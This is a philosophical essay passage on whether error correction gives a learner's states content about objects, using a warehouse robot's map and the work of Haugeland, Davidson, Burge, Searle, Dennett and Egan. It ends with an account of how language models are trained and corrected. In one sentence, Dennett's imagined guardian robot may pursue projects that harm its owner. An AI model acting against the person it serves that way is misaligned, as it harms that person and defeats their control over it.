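Once an entry is linked to an object, correction can still repair that link. Suppose the kidnapped robot later drives a full circuit of the warehouse and finds two posts where its map has one. If it stored all fifteen readings with a record of when it took them and how it had been moving, it can split the entry, assigning the first three readings to one post and the last twelve to the other. This gives it two accurate entries, of 4.0 m and 4.6 m. If it kept only the average of 4.48 m, it can measure both posts again, but it cannot recover the information it once had about A by correcting the entry.

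## Whether being about objects requires commitment to norms

The kidnapped robot can replace one bad map entry with two good ones without judging that it was wrong. It changes some stored numbers because they don't match others. John Haugeland, Donald Davidson and several other philosophers think this is not enough to count as recognising a mistake. In their view, only a thinker with some standard of correctness can be right or wrong about objects. If they are right, steps 1 and 2 of the six-step argument require too little of a learner.

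### Deer that turn into cows

In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, Haugeland says the question of how anything can be about anything comes down to how there can be a difference between being right and being wrong that depends on the things themselves. He gave a detailed answer in "Truth and Rule-Following", an essay in his book *Having Thought* (1998).

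His answer starts from two kinds of skill, which *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains with chess. *Mundane* skills let a player recognise the pieces and move them. *Constitutive* skills let her tell whether what happens on the board accords with the rules. Outside games, limits on what is possible take the place of rules. For example, deer can't turn into cows.

Suppose a walker sees a deer across a valley, comes closer and sees a cow. The two sightings conflict only if deer can't turn into cows, since otherwise the animal could have been a deer earlier and a cow now. Given that standard, the many close sightings of a cow "gang up on" the one distant sighting of a deer, as Haugeland puts it, and the walker counts the distant one as a mistake. This gives Haugeland a reply to the disjunction problem. The walker's state doesn't mean "deer or cow at a distance", because she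 treats the distant sighting as an error.

For Haugeland, objects are what can show our results to be mistaken. They can do so only if our standards exclude something we could recognise if it happened. A chess player could recognise a rook moving diagonally, although the rules forbid it. Haugeland calls such conceivable but impossible events the *excluded zone*.

The walker must also insist on her standards. If she decided that deer sometimes turn into cows after all, she would have no mistake to admit. If she did this whenever her sightings clashed, nothing could show any of them to be wrong. So she has to notice violations of her standards and refuse to accept them. Haugeland doesn't think agreement with other people can replace this commitment, because a whole community can be wrong about a deer in a way it can't be wrong about what it counts as a proper greeting.

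### What to do about 4.6 m

The robot's map puts the charging post at 4.0 m, and its new reading puts it at 4.6 m. These conflict only given some standard, such as that charging posts stay where they are. The rule that moves the map entry halfway towards each new reading contains no such standard. It produces a map from any sequence of readings, so it excludes none of them.

If the robot does have the standard, it can respond to a violation by rechecking the observation, repairing the skill that produced it, or changing the standard. To choose well, it needs other findings. Suppose its map puts a shelf, a door and the post at 7.0, 10.0 and 4.0 m from the robot.

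| New readings for post, shelf and door (m) | Likely fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6, 7.0, 10.0, but the post reads 4.0 on a second look | A stray echo | Discard the first reading |
| 4.6, 7.6, 10.6 | The sensor adds 0.6 m, or the robot is 0.6 m further back than it calculated | Recalibrate the sensor or correct the position |
| 4.6, 8.05, 11.5 | The sensor reads 15% too far | Recalibrate the sensor |
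| 4.6, 7.0, 10.0 every time | The original entry was wrong, or the post has moved | Revise the entry, and perhaps the standard |

The last row doesn't necessarily count against the standard, because the robot may have measured the post badly originally. But suppose the robot measures the post at 3.9 m the next day and 4.8 m the day after, while its readings for the shelf and the door don't change. With nothing left to correct, the robot has to consider that posts can move. The robot in the earlier trolley example never considered this possibility, because it could only keep adding fixed positions.

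Haugeland's standards help explain why two readings should count as contradictory and not just different, which error detection left open. But this explanation presupposes aboutness, because a standard for how posts behave is already about posts. Haugeland accepts that the skill of recognising objects and the skill of checking them against standards depend on each other. Nobody can recognise a rook without chess, or check the rules of chess without recognising rooks. That may well be true, but it means that aboutness comes with a whole set of skills, whereas the six-step argument was supposed to derive it from correction.

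### When the standard is what was wrong

Haugeland allows people to change their standards, but he says this changes "the game itself". *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that this makes the standards impossible to get wrong. Hilary Putnam imagined discovering that all cats had always been robots. If being an animal is part of the standard for cats, Haugeland has to say that we would have discovered there were no cats. It is more natural to say that there were cats and we were mistaken about them. Similarly, a robot that finds that its posts are on trolleys seems to have learned something about posts, rather than to have started dealing with something else.

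The paper recommends treating both findings and standards as open to correction. Haugeland worries that if standards are given up at the first sign of trouble, they don't really exclude anything. But a standard can be open to revision and still take several anomalies to overturn. Suppose the robot starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that posts never move. Suppose too that each displacement it can't explain is ten times as probable if posts can move as it is if they can't, independently of the others. The odds fall to 100 to 1 after one displacement, 10 to 1 after two and 1 to 1 after three, and until the fourth the robot does better to suspect its sensor. After the fourth, the odds are 10 to 1 against the standard.

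This robot keeps its standard despite early conflicts and can eventually give it up, and it does both by revising probabilities. A defender of steps 1 and 2 could therefore require a learner to have such standards without requiring anything beyond revision. Haugeland would say that the robot still doesn't care whether its findings conflict.

### Reckoning and judgment

In the interview, Haugeland says that nobody who "didn't give a damn" about conflicts between theory and observation could be a scientist. Caring usually means working to resolve them, but occasionally it means facing the possibility that the whole theory must be abandoned. He is confident that computers can't take on either responsibility, because a person can refuse to follow a rule while a machine can't refuse to run its highest-priority program. One might reply that the person is only following a higher-priority rule of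 her own. Haugeland calls this reply "absurd, and even vile" but gives little argument against it.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, applied similar ideas to AI in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). According to the University of Toronto, where he taught, he distinguishes *reckoning*, the calculating ability of computers, from *judgment*, which is deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. A system with judgment must be able to tell objects from its representations of them, and what is actual from what is possible or impossible. It must also have something at stake in these differences.

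Smith also asks how a system comes to treat the world as containing objects at all. He calls this *registering* the world. According to *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, he regarded it as an achievement that early AI researchers took for granted. The robot illustrates his complaint, because its engineers gave its map a format with entries for fixed objects and so did some of the registering before it took its first reading.

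Smith doesn't think that machines are incapable of judgment in principle. According to Schrier's (2021) *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, he objects to current approaches, not to a system's being artificial. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk abstract, Smith says that nothing in AI "as currently conceived" comes close to what judgment requires. His book's assessment of the systems of 2019 doesn't automatically apply to later ones, though its conditions for judgment might.

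Those conditions seem too demanding for aboutness, even if they are sensible for judgment. A warehouse manager who doesn't care whether her floor plan is right can still believe, falsely, that a post stands 4.0 m from the door, and her mistake is about that post. Haugeland says only that the deeper kind of responsibility must exist "at least sometimes and in some people", so perhaps the manager can think about posts because other people in her community uphold the standards. But then he needs to explain why a machine that works alongside those people can't rely on their commitment too.

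### The missing coin

Davidson, in *Racionalne životinje*, a translation of his 1982 essay "Rational Animals", argues that creatures without language have no beliefs. He discusses Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog barks up the oak. We would say the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. Davidson finds it hard to make sense of asking whether the dog also thinks the cat is in the oldest tree in sight, which happens to be the same tree. He also doubts that the dog has the many other beliefs about trees that either thought would need. He accepts that we can predict what the dog does by assuming it has beliefs, but points out that someone who knew no engineering could predict a heat-seeking missile the same way.

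His main argument concerns surprise:

- Anyone who has beliefs can be surprised to find one of them false.
- Surprise takes more than believing one thing and then another. A man who expected a coin in his pocket and finds none is surprised only if he is aware of the contrast between what he believed and what he has come to believe.
- This awareness is a belief about a belief. It requires the concept of belief, and with it the idea of a reality that doesn't depend on what he believes.
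- Only creatures that communicate in language have that concept.

Davidson concludes that only creatures with language have beliefs. He allows that a creature without language could tell colours apart, acquire skills and respond to new stimuli as it did to old ones. The robot could therefore revise its map for years without being surprised in his sense. He admits that he doesn't know how to prove the claim about language. He thinks communication is enough to give a creature the concept of objective truth, and he can't see how else a creature could get it.

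It is also doubtful that every believer must be capable of this kind of surprise. A child who finds her pocket empty may look on the floor because she now believes that the coin fell out, without ever comparing the two beliefs. Most children fail the standard false-belief tests until they are about four, yet a three-year-old who looks for a toy in the wrong box seems to be mistaken about where it is. Davidson could say that we talk this way for convenience, as with the missile. But we can explain the missile's behaviour better by saying that its designers wanted it to hit planes, and he concedes that we often have no better explanation for what animals do.

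He also considers Arthur, whom Donald Weiss imagined as a sort of superdog from another planet. Arthur has no language and has never dealt with another creature on Earth. One day he heats an unfamiliar metal, hammers it and finds it no softer than before. He tries again, more slowly, with the same result. He paces about and then sits still for fifteen minutes. Suddenly he jumps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds in working the metal.

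Weiss concludes that Arthur reflected on his beliefs. Davidson replies that Weiss assumes this in his choice of words, but he agrees that if Arthur really was surprised, he had beliefs. In Haugeland's terms, Arthur rechecked his observation and then changed his technique. He does not seem to have needed a language to do either.

### Two creatures and one cause

Another reason Davidson requires a second creature is that he thinks it helps to settle whether a state is about its distal cause, such as a post, or its proximal cause, such as the post's echo. James (2016), in *Triangulation, the Third Dogma, and the Problem of Objectivity*, traces Davidson's interest in this question to a long debate with Quine, who favoured the proximal cause. Davidson's answer is *triangulation*, in which two creatures respond to the same thing and to each other's responses. Different causal chains lead to the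 two creatures, but both chains start at the post, so the cause they share is out in the world.

He compares this to measuring distance. A person fixed in one place could tell an object's direction but not its distance. If she could move, she could take a second bearing and work out the distance.

The comparison is awkward for Davidson, because a person who can walk to the second viewpoint needs no partner. The robot can likewise measure the front of a post, drive round it and measure the back, and so respond to one post through two causal chains. Davidson needs the second creature to contribute more than a second viewpoint. He thinks that by talking to each other about an object, two speakers each get the notion of a shared world, about which either may be wrong. James distinguishes *basic* triangulation, which creatures without thought can take part in, from *linguistic* triangulation.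 Verheggen (2018), in *Davidson’s Semantic Externalism*, thinks Davidson's work on triangulation vindicates his earlier claims that language is essentially public and that having a language requires the concept of objectivity.

A second creature doesn't remove all the rival causes either. The workers who bolted the post down are also a cause of both robots' readings, and a steel upright might affect both robots just as a post does. *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* argues that triangulation leaves this kind of ambiguity in place, and that Davidson's reasons show at most that a thinker must be *able* to triangulate, not that it must have done so. Ludwig, in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, asks whether adding a second individual can help at all if a solitary one has no thoughts. This worry is serious because, to learn from a partner's response, a creature must connect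 it with the post and not with the air in between, which is the ability triangulation was supposed to explain.

### Making claims

In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) and *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin distinguish being directed at something from representing it as being a certain way. A frog's snapping is directed at flies because of how frogs evolved, but in their view the frog doesn't represent, truly or falsely, that a fly is there.

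Hutto and Myin argue that neither correlation nor natural selection can supply truth conditions. Smoke correlates with fire but is neither true nor false, and selection favors frogs that catch flies, however the frogs represent them. Hutto and Myin conclude that content with truth conditions arises only with social practices in which people use public symbols to make claims and hold one another to standards for using them. On this view, the robot might be directed at its charging post, but its map entry would have no content.

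This raises the question of how the practices began. A parent who corrects a child for calling a cow a horse takes the child to be wrong, and that seems to require content. Hutto and Glenda Satne reply that distinguishing the two kinds of directedness solves the problem, because creatures can attend to the same things, imitate each other and conform to each other's behaviour before any of them represents anything.

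Even if that is how it happened, it is unclear why many creatures' trained responses should generate truth conditions when one creature's can't. Kripke's sceptic could point out that a community's past answers fit both plus and quus. If the members' corrections of one another supply the missing norm, Hutto and Myin have to say why an animal's corrections of itself don't. They could answer that a lone animal has no standard apart from its own responses. But Haugeland's walker has one, because the cow in front of her conflicts with her earlier sighting whether or not anyone else is there. Hutto and Myin would have to deny that she could have acquired her standard about deer by herself.

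### Representing a table and representing what makes that possible

Tyler Burge thinks much of this tradition rests on a confusion. He calls its target view *Individual Representationalism*, which says that someone can represent the objective world only if they can also represent some of the conditions that make such representation possible (*Tyler Burge's Main Claims*, 2011). Davidson's argument from surprise is a clear example, because it requires a believer to have the concepts of belief and objective truth. Burge objects that theorists need these concepts to explain representation, but a child can see a table without them, just as she can speak in sentences without knowing what a sentence is.

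*Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012) reports that Burge takes perception to be widespread among infants and other animals, based on evidence that many of them have perceptual constancy. In an interview with Muñoz-Suárez, Burge says that an individual's mental states depend on the types of things it interacts with in its environment. This account of what fixes content doesn't mention commitment to norms.

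Burge's objection is strong against Davidson but weaker against the others. Hutto and Myin require only that someone take part in a practice, not that they represent the conditions for having content. Haugeland requires skills, and someone out walking could reject the idea of a deer turning into a cow without being able to explain what makes anything a deer. To answer them, Burge also has to show that perceivers need no commitment to standards.

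He does so by explaining how vision achieves constancy. Many objects could have produced a given image on the retina, and the visual system's processing favours those that are common in its surroundings, such as tables that keep their shape. The principles describing this processing are like laws, and neither the perceiver nor the visual system applies them in reasoning. The system therefore behaves as though tables keep their shape without anyone having to insist that they do.

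Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, use Haugeland's work to reply. They argue that constancy mechanisms are too similar to what Burge calls sensory registration for only one of the two to represent. They also think that constancy mechanisms, on their own, have only derived content. The kitchen scale that allows for the weight of the bowl gives some support to the first point. But even if constancy isn't enough, it doesn't follow that commitment is the missing condition.

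Haugeland would accept the consequence for infants and animals. In the interview he describes original intentionality, meaning aboutness that doesn't derive from anything else, as distinctive of humanity so far as we know. This is a serious problem for his view, because a child has to learn what is possible for objects, and if none of her early states are about objects, it is hard to say what she is learning about. The eleven-month-olds who banged a toy that had seemed to pass through a wall were at least behaving as if its solidity were in question.

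### Two robots and a delete command

If commitment matters, it should make some difference to what a learner does. Suppose two robots have the same map and have each taken ten readings. Nine matched the map exactly, but the tenth put a post at 4.6 m instead of the 4 m shown on the map, so the average error is 0.06 m. Each robot can delete the odd reading or use ten minutes of battery power to measure the post again. Deleting it reduces the average error to 0. If the robot measures the post twice more and gets 4.6 m both times, the average error rises to 0.15 m (1.8 m over 12 readings).

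A robot that only adjusts itself to reduce its recorded error will delete the reading, whereas a committed robot will go and look, even though this temporarily increases its recorded error. If it finds that its sensor overestimates distances by 15%, it will correct every distance it measured with that sensor, including those in aisles it hasn't visited since. The robot with the halfway rule will correct a distance only when it drives down the aisle again.

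Another test is to give each robot readings that are unremarkable individually but impossible together, such as two that put the same post in different aisles at the same moment. The robot that merely adjusts may accept both, since neither produces much prediction error, while the committed robot will look for the fault.

An engineer could build or train a robot to pass all these tests. Haugeland would presumably say that the robot still doesn't care, because it can't refuse to run its program. But this inability needn't change how the robot handles conflicts, so he would need another reason to think that it affects whether the map is about the post. For steps 1 and 2, requiring what the tests can detect seems enough, and it excludes the noise filter and the robot with the halfway rule. An infant might also fail the tests, but if Burge is right, she would still see the table.

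## Whether consciousness or an interpreter supplies determinate content

A robot that rechecks its readings and rejects impossible maps may still have a map entry that fits both a charging post and the post's undetached front half. Some philosophers conclude that something other than learning must determine which of the two the entry represents, and they propose consciousness. Others think nothing needs to determine this, because a state's content depends partly on what an interpreter wants to explain.

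### An argument by elimination

*Phenomenal character* is what it is like to be in a state, such as the way a red wall looks to someone. Theories of *phenomenal intentionality* use this character to explain how mental states are about things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* traces the label to papers by Terence Horgan and John Tienson (2002) and Brian Loar (2003).

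In 2012 Horgan and George Graham defended this kind of theory by appealing to determinacy. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Some thoughts have determinate content. When you think that a rabbit has run past, you are thinking of a rabbit and not of undetached rabbit parts.
2. The causal and functional facts about you fit several contents equally well.
3. So those facts don't determine which content your thought has.
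4. The only other thing that could determine it is the thought's phenomenal character.
5. So phenomenal character determines it.

Graham, Horgan and Tienson had already stated the conclusion that "content determinacy is fixed phenomenally", which Pautz quotes in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*.

Premise 2 is plausible but unproven. No theory based on correlation, selection or correction has ruled out every rival interpretation, but if a thinker uses separate states for animals and for their parts, we have a functional reason to distinguish the two. Premise 4 is also open to challenge, since Lewis would say that naturalness can make content determinate. Premise 1 rests mostly on how things seem to the thinker.

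### Searle's answer to Quine

John Searle defended premise 1 in 1987, in a reply to Quine. He agrees that if behaviour is all there is to meaning, no fact settles whether a speaker means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". But he says he knows from his own case that meaning one differs from meaning the other, and that he knows which he means. He concludes that there is more to meaning than behaviour. He adds that we couldn't understand Quine's claim unless we already grasped the difference.

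A follower of Quine can accept that "rabbit" and "rabbit part" differ in meaning but deny that this settles what Searle means by either. Suppose we reinterpret all of Searle's words together, so that "rabbit" applies to what we would call rabbit parts, and "rabbit part" applies to something else again. The two expressions still differ in meaning, and Searle can still say truly, "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits." His knowledge that they differ is therefore compatible with both interpretations. To rule one out, he has to claim an awareness of what he means that no reinterpretation of his words can affect. According to Premise 4, experience provides this awareness.

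### A man inside the robot

In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room, following English instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand Chinese merely by running such a program.

One reply was to give the computer a robot body, so that its symbols would be connected to things. Searle answered by imagining the man inside the robot. The man doesn't know that some of the symbols now come from a camera and others drive the motors. He still follows the same kind of instructions and doesn't know what any symbol means. Searle also pointed out that anyone who asks for a body has conceded that manipulating symbols is not enough.

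We can add revision to the story. The man receives "4.6", finds "4.0" on a card, and replaces it with "4.3" according to a rule. He has corrected the robot's map without any idea that the numbers concern a charging post.

This shows that the man doesn't understand the entry, but the map belongs to the robot, and a person can think something that none of her neurons understands. Searle answered a similar objection by supposing that the man memorises all the rules and does the work in his head. He argued that the man would still understand nothing. Even so, a system may have a state that is about something without understanding what the state is about. Burge's child sees a table without knowing what makes her state about the table. Searle's case is therefore stronger against the claim that the robot understands its map than against the claim that the map has content.

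### Does experience distinguish a rabbit from its parts?

Horgan and Tienson say that thinking about a rabbit feels different from thinking about a collection of undetached rabbit parts. It probably does, but the second thought also uses longer and odder words, which could explain the difference.

Perception offers a better test of whether consciousness makes content determinate. In *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*, White admits that claims about how experience does this have been "largely programmatic", and tries to improve on them with specific examples. Gestalt principles describe how we see separate elements as belonging together. When a rabbit hops through grass, its ears, back and legs move together, and we see one moving thing. If we then attend to an ear, the experience changes.

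That is a good reason to say that experience distinguishes the rabbit from its ear. It is less of a reason to say that experience distinguishes the rabbit from all its undetached parts taken together, which have the same outline and motion. A woman might have grown up using "rabbit" for such collections. When the animal hops past, she sees what you see and thinks the same word. If her experience matches yours but her thought has a different content, experience doesn't fix content. If her experience differs, a defender of the view that experience fixes content should be able to say how, without just repeating that she is thinking of parts.

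Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, object more generally that nobody has established that phenomenal character and content vary together in the right way, as they must if phenomenal character alone fixes content. They find too little reason to think that phenomenal character determines even the content of beliefs based on perception, and positive reason to doubt that it determines the content of any thought outside perception.

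Kripke rejected the view that meaning plus is a special kind of experience. Even if a woman had a distinctive feeling whenever she added, she couldn't work out from it that she should answer 125 rather than 5 when asked for 68 + 57. Defenders can reply that they mean an experience that is by its nature about addition, not a mere feeling like a headache. This reply avoids the objection only by assuming that the experience has determinate content, and it doesn't explain how an experience could have such content by its nature.

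Phenomenal character also seems unable to settle which particular object a thought is about. If a person and her exact duplicate elsewhere have the same experiences, those experiences can't explain why each thinks about her own house. Horgan, Tienson and Graham accept that some content also depends on connections to the outside world. So even a conscious learner would need causal contact to satisfy step 6 of the six-step argument.

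### What a thought presents and what its owner takes it to mean

In *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018), Angela Mendelovici deals with the apparent thinness of thought by distinguishing two kinds of content. A thought's *immediate* content is what it presents to the thinker at the time, which may be only a gist. A thought can also have content that the thinker *takes* it to have. Someone thinking quickly about bachelors may not have marriage in mind, but if asked, she would say that by "bachelor" she means an unmarried man. Her readiness to accept this explanation gives the thought a richer, derived content.

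A passing thought about a rabbit might similarly present only a gist that doesn't distinguish the animal from its parts. If the thinker would say "I mean the animal", that could supply the distinction.

This makes the theory more believable as a description of ordinary thinking, but it postpones the rabbit problem. The explanation "I mean the animal" uses the word "animal", which someone could also reinterpret. At some point an immediate content has to exclude the rival interpretation by itself. The theory also relies on what the thinker is disposed to accept, so Kripke's objections to dispositions apply here too.

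### Unconscious states and learners that aren't conscious

Most of what a brain does is unconscious, so anyone who bases content on consciousness must also account for unconscious states. Horgan and Graham suggest that the phenomenal character of conscious states fixes what those states are about. On their view, conscious states then serve as "anchor points", and every other state has whatever content makes the person's states as a whole rationally coherent. They are fairly optimistic that only one assignment of contents would do this.

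If experience fixes what seven of the ten names on a map refer to, the other three still allow six readings, provided we can shift the relations too, as on Putnam's map. All six are equally coherent. If experience also fixes what "left of" means, fewer readings remain, perhaps only one. The proposal therefore depends on how much is fixed by experience, which nobody has measured.

Frances Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), doubts that there are enough anchor points. She also argues that scientific practice does not support the proposal. The psychologist Randy Gallistel studied how the Tunisian desert ant forages, including when it succeeds and fails, and concluded that the ant represents its own position. His conclusion did not depend on what it is like to be the ant, if it is like anything. Horgan and Graham could answer that the evidence scientists use to attribute a content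 to a state need not be what gives the state that content.

Searle later took the stricter view that an unconscious state can be about something only if it could in principle become conscious. The early stages of vision, which detect sharp changes in light, would then have no content.

If these theories are right, a learner that isn't conscious has no anchor points, so its states are not determinately about anything, however well it revises its world-model. Whether the garden bird's states have determinate content would then depend on whether the bird is conscious, and we can't infer that from its record of corrections unless we also know how consciousness relates to learning.

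### A vending machine in Panama

Daniel Dennett denies that there is any deep fact for consciousness to supply. His example is a soft-drink machine built in the United States that goes into a state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. Some metal slugs also cause Q, and we call those cases mistakes because the makers wanted the machine to detect quarters.

Dennett imagines moving a vending machine from the United States to Panama. The machine enters a state, Q, whenever it accepts a coin as an American quarter. Between 1966 and 1984, Panama's quarter-balboas were struck from the same stock as American quarters, and standard vending machines couldn't tell them apart. Dennett says that whether Q is a mistake when someone inserts a quarter-balboa depends on why the machine is there. If the local franchise chose it because it detects quarter-balboas, it is correct from the first one it accepts.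 If it arrived by accident, the first acceptance means nothing, though later ones may come to mean "quarter-balboa" once people put the machine to use. The machine works the same way internally in both cases, and on Dennett's view there is no fact about what Q really means beyond why the machine was chosen and how it is used.

Dennett thinks that when the purposes and history of a state support more than one interpretation equally well, there is nothing more to find out about what it means. Most philosophers accept this about vending machines, but Dennett applies it to people too. Suppose someone takes a man called Jones to a planet where "schmorses" look just like horses, and shows him one. Many philosophers insist that Jones is then either wrongly thinking "horse" or correctly thinking "schmorse", but on Dennett's view there may be no fact about which.

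The vending machine doesn't learn, and Fred Dretske told Dennett that a robot could acquire content of its own by learning, although it couldn't have any on the day it was made. Dennett replied that the functions an individual gets from learning are just as open to interpretation as those it gets from evolution. The garden bird example gives him some support, since a full record of the bird's pecks and meals fit both "fly" and "flying nutritious thing".

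### A subtraction and a gloss

Egan holds that a scientific theory of how a system sees or reaches for things specifies a mathematical function and explains how physical states compute it. To reach for a cup, for example, the brain may subtract the position of the hand from the position of the cup. Egan points out that a sailor could use the same subtraction to plot a course to buried treasure.

Suppose our robot stands at (2, 1) on a grid marked in metres and its map puts the post at (6, 4). It computes:

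(6, 4) − (2, 1) = (4, 3)

The distance is √(4² + 3²) = 5 m. What Egan calls the theory *proper* includes this function, the steps by which the circuits compute it, and general facts about the surroundings, such as the correlation between the stored position and a post's location. These facts are enough to explain why the robot docks.

The theory does assign one kind of content, since describing a circuit as subtracting means treating its inputs and outputs as standing for numbers or vectors. Egan calls this *mathematical content*. Saying that the entry represents a charging post gives it *cognitive content*, which she regards as a *gloss*, an informal description that connects the mathematics to the ability we wanted to explain. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2020), Egan says that we choose between the frog's rival contents according to what we want to explain. "Fly"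 suits a study of the frog's place in its environment, and "small dark moving thing" suits a study of its visual system. We prefer "fly" to "undetached fly part" because theories are written in public language, which already treats flies as distinct objects.

On this view, revision is a real causal process, but calling it the discovery of a mistake is part of the gloss. A state misrepresents only relative to a task, such as finding the post. Steps 1 and 2 of the six-step argument would be useful ways of speaking, and step 5 would be true only after someone had chosen what to explain.

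Egan illustrates the role of interests with two physically identical visual devices. On Earth, one device's states vary with the edges of objects. On a planet where light behaves differently, the other's states vary with shadows, which also helps an animal see. An author who wants one textbook for both planets could say that the device represents "edgedows", a category covering edges and shadows. Nothing in nature rules out this description, but readers on Earth would find the textbook hard to use.

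Egan's 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation* extends her account from the sciences to perception and everyday talk of beliefs. Her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* summarises it in three claims: calling a state a representation doesn't presuppose a special relation between it and what it represents, the same state could have had a different content or none, and people attribute content for practical purposes. According to *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi 2026), the book compares ascribing a belief to measuring a temperature. "20 °C" locates a physical property on a scale of numbers without implying that the object contains a number. Similarly, "she believes that it is raining" uses a sentence to pick out a complex of causes in the believer.

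Orlandi isn't persuaded by the argument from rival contents. Being unable to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that our interests settle the question. It also doesn't matter that the same state might have meant something else in another system, just as a pressure gauge can measure altitude in one setting and tyre pressure in another. These objections seem right, but they show only that the surroundings and the mechanism exclude many contents, which Egan accepts. They don't explain what determines which of the remaining contents the state has.

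Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, attack the boundary between theory and gloss. Neuroscientists find a vehicle by looking for activity that correlates with something they take it to represent. They may then decide that the vehicle is the timing of a cell's firing, or a whole population of cells, rather than one cell's firing rate. If scientists need content to find the vehicles, it is odd to leave content out of the theory. In the Brains Blog's *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that researchers have to look for a stimulus or behaviour. Answering a reader with a similar worry, she says that the ability being explained is described in terms of content, but the explanation need not be. This is a fair distinction between how scientists find an explanation and what the explanation contains, though it applies most clearly to finished theories, which are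 rare in neuroscience.

### The cost to explanation

We normally say that the robot drove 5 m *because* its map put the post there. If content is only a gloss, this "because" is misleading. Egan accepts this and says that content "doesn't causally explain anything", because the vehicle does the causing, while the content highlights part of the causal story. For example, "fly" highlights what normally sets off the frog's state, and "frog food" highlights what the resulting snap does for the frog.

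*Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues against Egan that content is a genuine part of the explanation in some areas of the field. A defender of content could add that it covers cases that differ physically. Two robots could store the post's position in quite different hardware, and both would miss it if staff moved it overnight. "Their maps were wrong" explains both failures. Egan can explain both too, by saying that each robot had a state that normally correlates with the post's position but didn't that morning. Her explanation loses little except the word "wrong". Shea reports that she has also made the charge against his own theory, objecting that contents explain nothing in it either. He rejects the objection.

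Dennett instead thinks that attributing beliefs picks out real patterns in behaviour, which someone who tracked only the physics would miss. These patterns justify the attributions even if two interpretations sometimes capture them equally well.

The appeal to consciousness has a similar drawback. If an unconscious robot could revise its map and dock exactly as a conscious one does, whatever consciousness adds to the content makes no difference to the docking. Horgan and Graham could say that consciousness does affect behaviour in people, but they would then have to explain what it contributes that an unconscious process couldn't.

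### What follows for people

Dennett imagines a person who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to carry and protect the capsule she sleeps in. The robot has to find energy, learn from its errors and form alliances, and it may eventually pursue projects that harm its owner. Dennett argues that if the robot's states have only borrowed content because someone designed it for a purpose, then so do ours, because natural selection designed us to preserve our genes. This argument works against anyone whose only objection to machines is that they have designers, but it doesn't answer Searle's objection that the robot lacks whatever it is in a brain that produces understanding.

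Those who appeal to consciousness face a different difficulty in explaining human thought. A human brain is also a system of causes and functions that revises its models. If causal and functional facts can't fix content, human thought has determinate content only if consciousness adds something to those facts. But many philosophers believe that consciousness results from the right functional organisation. If they are right, functional facts do fix content, by producing consciousness, and premise 2 is false as it stands. A machine with the same organisation would then be conscious and have determinate thoughts. To exclude machines in general, a defender needs a separate argument that they can't be conscious.

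If the robot's entry means "post" partly because an engineer wants to explain how the robot docks, her wanting to explain this also has content. If that content depends on another interpreter's purposes, the same question arises about that interpreter. Egan's 2014 paper leaves room for an answer, because it treats the content of our own thoughts as something for science to explain and doesn't claim to have explained it. The 2025 book rules out that answer by applying the gloss to ordinary beliefs as well. Egan can say that the engineer's states cause her to choose the word "post" whether or not anyone interprets them. But then those causes select the word, and her purposes are only a further gloss.

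Dennett accepts that human thought has no deeper meaning behind the best interpretations of it, a conclusion Searle considers absurd. To explain why our thoughts nevertheless seem definite, Dennett later composed a small crossword with two solutions that each fit every clue. Such puzzles are hard to make, and larger ones are harder, because every answer has to fit those that cross it. A person's beliefs, actions and corrections constrain one another in a similar way, so we may never find two very different interpretations that both make good sense of her whole life. But Putnam's shift always produces another interpretation, however many constraints there are.

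## Language models and AI agents as test cases

The robot can check its map by driving to the post and plugging in, but a language model that handles only text has no comparable check. The model is a neural network that takes a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Software builds an answer by repeatedly picking a likely token, adding it to the sequence and running the network again. Such a model is a difficult case for step 4 of the six-step argument because everything that corrects it is more text.

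Here, an AI agent means a language model with tools, such as a search engine, a program that runs code, or a robot's sensors and motors. Agents are closer to the robot, but they raise a problem about names that the robot doesn't.

### Where correction happens

Developers first train a language model to predict text. Suppose the model gives "away" a probability of 0.2 after "the post is four metres", and the next word in the text is "away". The training program computes an error, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 1.61. It then adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model transforms its input. If the probability of "away" rises to 0.3, the error on the same text falls to about 1.20.

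Developers then usually *fine-tune* the model. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Sometimes a program scores the answers instead, for example by running the model's code against tests.

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. If a user writes that the post is 4.6 m away, not 4.0 m, the correction becomes part of the model's input, and later answers can reflect it. An agent can also get corrections from its tools, as when it runs a program, gets an error message and rewrites the code.

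| Where | What computes the error | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on text | The training program, from the token that came next | The weights | Until further training |
| Fine-tuning on preferences | People, or a second model that predicts their choices | The weights | Until further training |
| Fine-tuning against a checker | Tests, or a program that checks proofs | The weights | Until further training |
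| Conversation | The user, or the model if it notices a conflict in the text | Later answers | Until the conversation ends |
| Tools and sensors | A compiler, a test or a measurement | Answers, actions and stored notes | As long as the agent goes on loading the notes |

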